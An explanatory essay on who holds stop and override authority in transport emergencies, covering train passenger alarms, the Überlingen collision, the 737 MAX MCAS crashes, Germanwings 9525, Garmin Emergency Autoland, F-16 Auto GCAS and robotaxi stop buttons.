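On June 3, 1998, the metal rim of a wheel on the first carriage of a German high-speed train broke shortly before the train reached the town of Eschede. The train was travelling at about 200 km/h, and part of the broken rim came up through the carriage floor. The train ran on for some 6 km to a road bridge, where the disaster happened. It derailed and 101 people died, as DW's *Germany recalls the Eschede train disaster* (2018) reports.

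At that speed, 6 km takes 108 seconds. A train that just met today's European limit of 1,500 metres for an emergency stop would have had to start braking within about 81 seconds to stop before the bridge. Under the present rule, an alarm would take up to 11 of those seconds to apply the brakes if the driver didn't respond, leaving about 70 for a passenger to pull it. But if a passenger had to walk through the train to find a conductor, and the conductor walked back to look at the damage before braking, that could easily take all the available time. Late braking might still have helped by slowing the train before it reached the bridge, although nobody can be sure how a carriage with a loose rim would have behaved under hard braking.

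A passenger who sees metal burst through the floor can be right that the train should stop without knowing what has broken. But passengers pull the same handle for a fire, and in a tunnel the driver should stop for the broken part and keep moving for the fire. The driver can't tell from the alarm alone why it was pulled, but a few words over an intercom could explain the reason. On trains with no other staff aboard, the European specification requires a voice link between the driver and the place where the alarm was activated. If there are other staff, the link may connect the driver to them instead, so someone may still have to walk over and ask.

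Sometimes both kinds of damage occur together. On May 27, 2011, the conductor of an express train in Hokkaido, in northern Japan, heard a strange noise and felt vibration. The driver stopped at once, inside a 685-metre tunnel. Smoke entered the rear three carriages. The conductor moved passengers forward while the driver tried to restart the train and drive out, but it had derailed and wouldn't move. Fire eventually destroyed all six carriages. The 248 passengers got out largely on their own initiative, and none died.

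Stopping a derailed train was surely right, even in a tunnel, but the delay in evacuating it is harder to defend. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that JR Hokkaido, the company running the train, required its crews to confirm a fire by sight before treating it as one. Other Japanese railway companies did not require this. A crew may never see the flames in a dark tunnel full of smoke, so the rule delayed the evacuation. The companies all told drivers to avoid stopping in tunnels, but they gave crews no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

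Confirming an emergency before stopping is useful when the crew can do it in a second or two and a mistaken stop would be dangerous. In Hokkaido the train had already stopped, and passengers could have started preparing to leave while the crew looked for the fire. Even when the driver is allowed to choose where to stop, everyone else should be able to act before the emergency is confirmed.

### When passengers get no answer

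Passengers who raise an alarm and notice no response may act on their own. In 2013 an electric motor failed on a London Underground train at Holland Park and filled a carriage with smoke. People pulled the alarm, saw no reaction and couldn't open the doors. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. According to Perez, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear spread because passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff.

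Something similar happened at Clapham Common in May 2023, when a train stopped with two of its six carriages still in the tunnel. Around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. The investigators thought the Underground's failure to apply what it had learned at Holland Park might have contributed.

The alarms had worked on both trains, but nobody told the passengers. People standing on the track of an electric railway face other trains and live rails, which they may understand less well than smoke. A driver who delays a stop, or keeps the doors shut after one, therefore needs to tell passengers what is happening. The European rule requires a sign of acknowledgement at the alarm, which should help the person who set it off. It won't do much for someone at the other end of a packed carriage, and passengers can't learn from it why the doors are still closed.

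On a driverless metro, somebody in a control room has to make this decision instead. The urban version of the European alarm standard allows for this, covering communication between passengers and either the driver or an operations control centre, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*. A controller may be able to see where other trains are and whether the next platform is clear, which a driver often can't. But one controller may look after many trains, and a power cut or smoke in a tunnel could set off alarms on several of them together. Ten seconds isn't long to find the right train on a screen and decide what to do with it.

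The connection between the train and the control room may also fail. A driverless train following the main-line rule would brake when nobody acknowledged the alarm, perhaps halfway between stations with no staff aboard. Where stations are only a minute or two apart, it would often be safer to run on to the next one and open the doors there. Running on would be wrong if the train were dragging somebody or had damaged wheels. The immediate stop at platforms is therefore especially important on a driverless metro, because no one in a cab will hear shouting or look back along the train.

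### Stop signals that anyone can send

Anyone can pull a passenger alarm, including pranksters. Perez cites the English train company Greater Anglia, which recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of nearly 19 minutes each. A driver can acknowledge an alarm in seconds, so most of the delay presumably came from finding out what had happened and resetting the device. The ten-second rule reduces the disruption from some pranks because a driver who suspects one can continue to a station, but a prank at a platform still stops the train.

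Railways have also long used stop signals from outside the train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a broken-down train had to walk back along the line at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km), which would take about a quarter of an hour. On the way, the guard fixed small explosive charges called detonators to the rail. The wheels of the next train set them off, and its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed the bang, the driver had to treat this as a danger signal. Drivers, guards and gatekeepers carried detonators on duty, so any of them could warn the next train of an obstruction.

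Later crews could use a device on the rails that made the signalling system treat that stretch of line as occupied. The *Kitaguni*'s crew used one in 1972. It turned a signal red, and an oncoming express stopped about 2 km from the fire, as Yoshida recounts. That express later picked up about 250 people walking through the tunnel and backed out with them, according to Hisamune and Nakayama.

None of these signals includes authentication, a check that the sender has the right to send it, and this is partly why they are dependable. A guard on a dark line needs no password, and a driver can obey the bang of a detonator without knowing who put it there. Each added check could cause a genuine warning to fail, perhaps because a credential has expired or one train carries older equipment. A train that rejects a genuine stop signal may collide with something, while accepting a false one usually causes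 only a delay.

This reasoning holds best when an abuser can't do much at once. A person has to be aboard the train to misuse an alarm handle, or beside the track to misuse a detonator. A stop signal sent by radio can reach every train within range, which is useful when wreckage blocks several tracks. But if the trains obey the signal without authenticating it, anyone who can imitate it can stop all of them from a distance and may be hard to find afterwards.

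False stops can also cause harm. Sudden braking can throw standing passengers off their feet. A false signal may halt a train in a tunnel, where the driver would never have chosen to stop. If false signals become common, drivers may start to doubt the real ones.

Authentication would make radio stop signals much harder to fake, but the requirements for stopping and restarting could differ. A train could brake for a signal it couldn't verify, then require a verified message before resuming normal speed. That way, a faulty credential would cause a longer delay instead of a collision. Robot cells separate stopping from restarting in a similar way.

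It wouldn't prevent someone from sending the false signal again as soon as the trains were moving. To keep traffic running despite repeated false signals, controllers would need a slower method, such as letting a driver who had spoken to them go forward at a speed low enough to stop short of anything visible on the line.

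## Who prevails when airliner crews, controllers and automation disagree

An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so the closest its crew can come to an emergency stop is to disconnect some of the automation, or go against an instruction, and then do the work themselves. Airline passengers have no such control, but some small aircraft have an Emergency Autoland button, which passengers can press to make the aircraft land itself if the pilot collapses.

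The pilot in command, normally the captain on an airliner, has the legal authority to make the final decision. The current US rule, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes this pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. The 2013 edition of the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also lets the pilot break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) give the captain full authority over the other crew members.

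This settles who decides, but a captain may have only a few seconds and two sources of advice that contradict each other.

### Climb or descend over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. They were a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots aboard and a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

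Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and announces "traffic" when one may be a threat. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions. The pilots then have about five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre by hand.

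Germany's accident investigators timed the last minute to the second in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The captain orders a descent while the controller is still speaking | |
| 36 | | The descent begins, and at the same moment TCAS announces "climb" | TCAS announces "descend", and the captain starts down about two seconds later |
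| 33 | | The copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction, then places the other aircraft on the wrong side | The crew acknowledges and keeps descending | |
| 22 | | | TCAS announces "increase descent" |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's message | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS announces "increase climb", and the copilot speaks up again | |
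| 0 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. According to a Swiss statement in *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the appendices to BFU's report, the aircraft would have avoided each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Instead, one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew does the opposite of what it calls for, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two stayed too close in height for a reversal.

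The Tupolev's captain had some reason to trust the controller, who sounded urgent and mentioned the other traffic twice. He couldn't tell that the controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions. The controller was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a late Airbus towards another airport. Maintenance work had shut down the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

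The copilot who questioned the descent seems to have understood TCAS better than the captain did. But he had no official duties on that flight and was sitting behind the other pilots, and according to the BFU he wasn't assertive enough to make the captain reconsider. In this case, the captain's clear authority over the crew made it easier for a wrong decision to stand.

Russia objected to the report's account of the causes, arguing that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the TCAS instruction to climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. This may explain why they kept descending later, but not what they did in the first few seconds, since the recorded data show the Tupolev still close to 36,000 feet when TCAS first announced "climb". Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew, who were on the same radio frequency, could have heard the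 Tupolev's instructions and avoided the collision. Perhaps they could, but they had only seconds to work out that the other crew was disobeying TCAS.

The rules at the time were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could take this to mean that the controller had priority, but the designers had intended TCAS as a last resort for when the controller had already failed. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

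So the failure lay in leaving the captain free to choose between the controller and TCAS. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has "no better basis" for it than TCAS. In October 2002 it recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, has since adopted such a rule. Pilots must also never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory.

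The rule limits the captain's discretion and temporarily removes the controller's control of the aircraft. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic affected by the manoeuvre. A controller who knows about the advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller becomes responsible again when the crew reports returning to the assigned path and the controller acknowledges the report, or when the crew accepts a new instruction. This is aviation's version of restart authority, and it requires both the crew and the controller to know who has control.

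The controller at Überlingen never learned of the TCAS advisories. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, and a call from the Airbus overlapped part of their message. BFU therefore recommended developing an automatic link to show controllers any TCAS advisory. It also recommended always having at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich, and simulator or computer-based training for Russian crews. These measures cost more than changing a sentence in a manual, but the rule that TCAS takes priority over the controller depends on them. A pilot who has never practised disobeying a controller may hesitate to do it at night with a collision half a minute away.

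### The trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX

TCAS deserved priority because its information was better than the pilots'. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function acted on false data from a single sensor, and the crew had to overrule it.

The function, called MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps hold the nose up or down. Pilots adjust this angle, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by trimming the nose down. Boeing also needed the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation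 agency.

MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If one sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS could trim the nose down for about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. A faulty sensor could make this cycle repeat indefinitely.

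Pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric motor from the stabiliser. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand, having lost electric trim, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had already done. It was therefore best to trim the nose back up before using the switches, but a crew wouldn't necessarily know that.

#### What Boeing expected of pilots

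US rules require pilots to be able to counter the failure of such a system without exceptional skill or strength, by switching it off or overriding it. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would notice the unwanted trim, promptly trim against it and, if it continued, follow the memorised runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. According to KNKT, Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds.

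Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator. But *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. They left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, including false stall warnings and different speed and altitude readings on the two pilots' displays. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilots would fully undo each one.

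Based on this optimistic estimate of how pilots would behave, Boeing classed an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". It therefore didn't have to carry out the more detailed analyses that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

#### What three crews did

The first crew to face the problem survived. On the evening of October 28, 2018, they took off from Denpasar, in Bali, in a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off and kept running throughout the flight. MCAS trimmed the nose down several times, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain moved the switches to cutout. He later tried them in the normal position, but the trimming resumed at once, so he moved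 them back to cutout. The crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta.

The Lion Air pilots pulled back on the control column within two or three seconds of the first MCAS activation, about as Boeing had assumed. But they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, according to KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator. Reacting to a heavy control column takes far less thought than working out that an unfamiliar function is moving the stabiliser. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manuals, and Lion Air's pilots had no training on it.

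After landing, somebody returned the cutout switches to normal. The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude displays but did not record the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. According to the official finding, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, these omissions made it harder for the maintenance staff and the next crew to take the right action. The 737's switches showed no sign that anyone had needed them, whereas in a factory the next person would have found a padlock on the power switch and known that something was wrong.

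The next crew took off from Jakarta the following morning as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and the displays disagreed. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer took more than a minute to find it and start reading. The checklist dealt with only one of the symptoms and didn't lead them to the cutout switches. Meanwhile, a controller gave them eight heading changes. The crew had reported a flight control problem but hadn't declared an emergency.

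MCAS activated more than 20 times over six minutes, and the captain countered it by trimming the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming this took. Over the next 50 seconds or so, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The first officer had to pull harder and harder, eventually with 103 pounds (about 47 kg) of force. Certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds, and only briefly with both hands. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

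After the crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin pointing to the runaway stabiliser procedure. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS activation and apparently used them. According to the NTSB, which drew on Ethiopia's preliminary report, the stabiliser was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. They found that they couldn't trim by hand; at high speed, the force of the air on the stabiliser can make the trim wheel very hard to turn. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

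Some ordinary pilots will fail to use a safety control correctly if they must first diagnose the problem amid several false alarms and then follow the right sequence. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, made a similar point in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, saying there was a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what the crews had experienced. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches and still crashed. Boeing's defenders can point out that the first Lion Air crew found the switches without knowing about MCAS, but that crew had a third pilot to help. Better flying might also have saved flight 610, since KNKT found weaknesses in the crew's communication and in the first officer's aircraft handling, some of which had already appeared in training.

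The captain formally had final authority throughout, but MCAS could reverse the crew's decision every few seconds, and they could overrule it permanently only by finding and using two switches that also disabled electric trim. Boeing therefore redesigned MCAS to activate only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited its effect so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. This is a better remedy than telling pilots to react faster, because a crew can keep the nose up before they understand the problem.

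With the redesign, the aircraft flies without MCAS if the sensors disagree, so the pilots lose its help at steep angles. A missed activation is probably safer than a false one, since MCAS matters only in unusual conditions and a false activation can happen just after take-off. Boeing also had to revise its manuals and training, although it had added MCAS partly to avoid extra training. Airlines in the United States could not carry passengers on the MAX again until late 2020.

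### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

Rules that give the crew final authority depend on the crew wanting to land safely. On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, now alone, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to be let in and tried to break the door down, but it held. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

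The door was that strong because hijackers had entered the cockpits of four airliners in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Regulators then required doors that could resist intruders and that pilots could keep locked in flight. But if the pilots passed out, nobody would be able to open the door from outside. Airbus therefore provided an emergency code that cabin crew could enter on a keypad outside the cockpit. The code sounded a warning in the cockpit and opened the door after a short delay, unless someone inside moved a switch to "lock", which kept the door locked and disabled the keypad for several minutes.

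The emergency code, like a train's passenger alarm between stations, took effect if nobody answered. It would have unlocked the cockpit door so that the crew could reach a pilot who had fainted. A switch in the cockpit let the pilots refuse entry, because a hijacker might force a cabin crew member to reveal the code. The designers had allowed for an attacker outside the door and a helpless pilot inside, but a pilot who was himself the attacker could use the same switch to keep everyone else out.

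No simple change to the lock solves this. If the code always opened the door, a hijacker who obtained it could get in. Letting staff on the ground unlock the door would require a secure link to every aircraft and would give attackers another target. Regulators kept the basic design and changed who was in the cockpit. Within days of the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people there at all times, as US airlines already did, with a flight attendant coming in whenever a pilot left.

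A flight attendant in the cockpit probably couldn't take over the flying but might be able to open the door, and a pilot planning something similar would have to act in front of a witness. But the two-person rule also meant that the door stayed open longer and more people went in and out, which weakened the protection against hijackers. The second person could also be a threat. In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017, saying that it did not improve safety.

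## Emergency Autoland, a landing button for passengers who cannot fly

An airliner has a second pilot who can take over if the first collapses, but many small aircraft fly with only one. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger landed a King Air C90A safely in 2024 after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. Few passengers could do that. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, designed Emergency Autoland for this situation. US regulators first certified it in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026).

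Garmin made Autoland able to start itself because sometimes nobody aboard can press a button. The Air Current traces Garmin's idea to a Learjet that lost cabin pressure over the United States in October 1999. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

### Starting the system

Each manufacturer puts the button somewhere different. On the Piper M600, it is under a plastic guard on the panel in front of the passenger. AOPA's *Hands off* describes a recessed red button on the ceiling of Cirrus's Vision Jet, within reach of the front and middle rows. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the Epic has buttons in several parts of the cabin. Daher's *Pilot's Operating Handbook* (2019) allows "any person on board" to press the button, with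 no minimum age or training.

Autoland can also start itself in three situations.

- If the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft first descends automatically, by default to 15,000 feet. If nobody has cancelled the descent by then, Autoland takes over.
- If the pilot lets the aircraft bank or dive too far, the autopilot nudges it back and eventually levels the wings. Autoland starts after two minutes in this "level" mode.
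- If the pilot hasn't touched anything for a long time, the screens ask "Are you alert?" The aircraft descends if nobody responds, and Autoland follows.

In each case the system treats a lack of response as a sign that the pilot can't fly, much as a train brakes when its driver doesn't acknowledge a passenger alarm. The pilot may only be busy, so the system allows time to cancel. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) gives a delay of two minutes before an automatic start and up to ten seconds after someone presses the button.

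### The flight to the runway

Autoland first sends a mayday call on the frequency the pilot was using and sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code. It then flies straight and level for 25 seconds unless there is high ground nearby. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this gives controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way.

Next it chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or closer if fuel is short. It compares runway lengths, wind, weather and terrain, and considers only airports with a published satellite-navigation approach. A synthetic voice announces the airport, the runway and the minutes remaining. The aircraft then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and usually shuts down its engines. A video shows the passengers how to open the door.

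Autoland can send messages to controllers but can't follow their instructions. It doesn't detect other aircraft or respond to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, so controllers and other pilots have to keep traffic clear of it. It can't break off a landing if the runway is blocked. Some older versions of the software may select a closed runway, according to the Civil Aviation Authority.

| Person | Starting Autoland | Cancelling it | Changing the airport |
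|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | One press | One press, but somebody must then fly | Cannot |
| Pilot | One press, in an emergency | One press, at any time | Only by cancelling and flying there |
| Controller | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot, but can clear other traffic away |

### What stops a frightened passenger from cancelling

A pilot cancels Autoland by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel or the autopilot key on the panel. Neither control is locked or requires a code, so a passenger in a front seat could press one too. A passenger can turn Autoland on without knowing how to fly, but only a pilot can make good use of regaining control. Garmin relies on that difference in skill and on keeping passengers' hands away from the buttons.

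Requiring a code to cancel Autoland would be risky. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, notes that a pilot who has passed out from lack of oxygen may recover and want to land the aircraft. Someone who has just regained consciousness might be unable to enter a code. Without one, however, Autoland offers no protection against a pilot who intends to crash, like the one on Germanwings flight 9525, because that pilot could cancel it.

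Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that one of the biggest worries was "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do". Garmin tries to give them something safer to do. Most of the flight instruments disappear from the screens, leaving a map, the time to landing and a reminder that the passenger doesn't need to do anything. The small touchscreens become push-to-talk buttons for speaking to controllers.

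The control wheel and pedals move by themselves during the landing, and a passenger might well grab them. Franklin advises pilots to tell passengers before take-off to keep their hands and feet clear. General Aviation News' *Garmin introduces Autoland* (2019) reports that if someone does disconnect the system, a message explains how to turn it back on. The message should work at 10,000 feet, but a passenger who hits the wrong button just above the runway may not have time to read it.

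Garmin put dozens of employees who weren't pilots into aircraft and asked what they would want to see if the pilot collapsed. According to AOPA, Garmin's engineers at first wanted to ignore the passengers and concentrate on the landing, but the trials changed their minds. But these passengers knew a healthy pilot was sitting beside them, so the trials can't show how well the screens would calm someone whose pilot had just died.

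Needless presses are easier to deal with. Guards and recessed buttons prevent most accidental presses, and on the Vision Jet the pilot has a few seconds to cancel before anything happens. If the pilot is healthy, a needless press may lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation with an air traffic controller. Failing to press when the pilot is unconscious could kill everyone aboard, so it makes sense to let a nervous passenger press the button too readily.

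The harder case is a pilot who is awake but confused, perhaps by a stroke or lack of oxygen. If a passenger presses the button, the pilot may feel fine and cancel Autoland. The system cannot tell which of them is right, so it follows the most recent command. The passenger could press the button again, but would need to be confident enough to overrule the only trained person aboard.

The Vision Jet also has a parachute for the whole aircraft. If Autoland can't find a suitable runway, the screens display step-by-step instructions for the passenger to pull the parachute handle.

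### The first emergency landing, with two healthy pilots

Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, but there were no passengers, so the landing didn't test any of these protections. A King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The automatic descent and then Autoland started by themselves, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

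The pilots were able to fly. Niles reports in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* that they stayed alert throughout and needed no medical treatment. They could have cancelled Autoland at any point but decided to leave it on and watch it. The company's reasons, quoted by Thurber in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, were cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained pressure failure and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function".

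That last reason caused trouble on the radio. Autoland kept announcing "pilot incapacitation", which was untrue. The pilots could speak only on the emergency frequency, and one of them was puzzled that he couldn't change it. According to AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*, another pilot who was listening told him he would have to cancel Autoland first. The tower controller treated the King Air as having no radio and radioed, "if you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land". The airport closed to other traffic.

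The flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River relied on the pilot in command's authority to break a rule in an emergency, which seems a fair reading of the law. It is harder to say whether using that authority was wise, because Garmin designed and certified Autoland for an aircraft with no pilot able to fly it.

Airliners' automatic landing systems have duplicate or triplicate equipment. Garmin thought that requiring the same of Autoland would make it too expensive for small aircraft, and regulators agreed to relax some of the standards because an aircraft without a conscious pilot will probably crash without the system. If, hypothetically, such a system failed in one landing out of a hundred, it would still greatly improve safety when the pilot was unconscious, but it would probably be much more dangerous than letting two healthy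 pilots land.

The pilots' reasons for letting Autoland fly were strongest at 23,000 feet, in cloud, with a fault that might have got worse. Doing so also left them free to deal with the fault. Their reasons were weaker nearer the ground, because if a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, one of them would have had to notice it, cancel Autoland and climb away within seconds. The Air Current found no mention in the manual supplement that Autoland can't detect a vehicle and climb away by itself.

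The FAA said it was investigating. The NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The account of why the pilots left the system on comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending them.

Garmin said it would look for improvements. A useful one would be a button, similar to Herrmann's intervention button, that pilots could press to signal that they were awake. Autoland would then stop announcing that they were incapacitated and give them back the radios, but would keep flying the aircraft.

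In October 2026, Daleo counted the Colorado landing as the only recorded real-world activation. A press that a pilot cancels within seconds may go unrecorded, so this count is little help in estimating how often passengers press the button by mistake. It does mean that no passenger had yet used the button to survive a pilot's collapse.

### A fighter jet that takes control for a moment

The US Air Force has more experience with systems that take over from unconscious pilots. A hard turn in an F-16 can drain enough blood from the pilot's brain to cause a blackout, and a diving jet may hit the ground before the pilot wakes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb and then returns control to the pilot, as Airman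 Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes.

The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One reason to put preventing collisions last is that pilots may switch off a system that interferes too often. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16's six earlier warning systems often annoyed pilots by sounding too early, and some pilots ignored them or switched them off. The warnings were also no use to a pilot who had blacked out.

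Pilots also wanted to be able to overrule it. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes a member of the team that tested an early version on an F-16. The team first let pilots override every movement, but found that pushing the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. So they locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during the recovery, but still let the pilot pull up harder. A pilot could always switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or a push of 19 pounds (about 9 kg).

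This keeps a half-conscious pilot from interrupting the recovery by accident and still lets an alert pilot refuse it. Autoland could likewise require a longer press to cancel, which might keep a panicking passenger from turning it off. But pilots are used to the autopilot disconnect button working instantly, and a pilot who had to take over near the runway could lose seconds they need.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither page is dated, and the lower figure may be older. Some of these pilots might have recovered without help. The clearest case is in Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016), which describes video from the cockpit display showing the system rescuing a pilot who had blacked out.

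### When there is no pilot to take over

Some new aircraft are meant to carry passengers with no pilot aboard. China's aviation regulator certified one of them, EHang's two-seat EH216-S, in October 2023, and staff at a ground control centre monitor its flights. Wisk, owned by Boeing, has applied for US certification of a four-seat aircraft that people on the ground would supervise.

In these aircraft, a passenger could sensibly use a landing button only to ask for an earlier landing. The aircraft is already flying itself, so the passenger can't hand control to it, and nobody aboard could usefully take control back. Somebody on the ground, or the aircraft itself, would have to decide where to land.

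Reliable Robotics, which is automating the Cessna Caravan, expects to keep a pilot in command but move that pilot to the ground. Brandon Suarez, a vice president there, told The Air Current that the company was asking what information and capability people need before they can be held accountable for a flight. A remote pilot may know the weather and the nearest landing site but can't smell smoke in the cabin. A passenger can smell the smoke but may not know what is below the aircraft.

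The rule for trains between stations would suit a passenger aircraft with a remote pilot fairly well. A passenger would press a button and speak to the remote pilot, who could choose a landing site or continue the flight if the alarm was false. If nobody answered within a few seconds, perhaps because the link had failed, the aircraft would automatically divert to the nearest suitable site. A button that made the aircraft descend at once would be worse, since it might come down on a motorway or in a river.

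## What a robotaxi passenger's stop button does

A car can halt within seconds almost anywhere it drives, so a robotaxi's passengers, unlike an aircraft's, could have a true stop command. However, the car may stop where it is unsafe to get out. A passenger who sees flames in the cabin needs to leave quickly, but climbing out in the middle lane of a motorway may be as dangerous as staying in the car.

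### The roadside first, then the lane

Robotaxi developers jointly addressed passenger stop buttons in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), a two-page paper on driverless vehicles that carry paying passengers. Its examples of an emergency are a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence from another passenger, and a danger outside, such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge.

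When a passenger presses the button, the vehicle should first look for a place outside the traffic lanes where it can stop immediately. If it finds none, it should make a controlled stop in its own lane. It may then switch on its hazard lights and wait until someone such as the fleet operator authorises it to move. A vehicle that may stand there for a long time needs a way to hold still without its power supply, presumably so it can't roll away if the power fails. The vehicle could also warn passengers that other vehicles may be passing close by.

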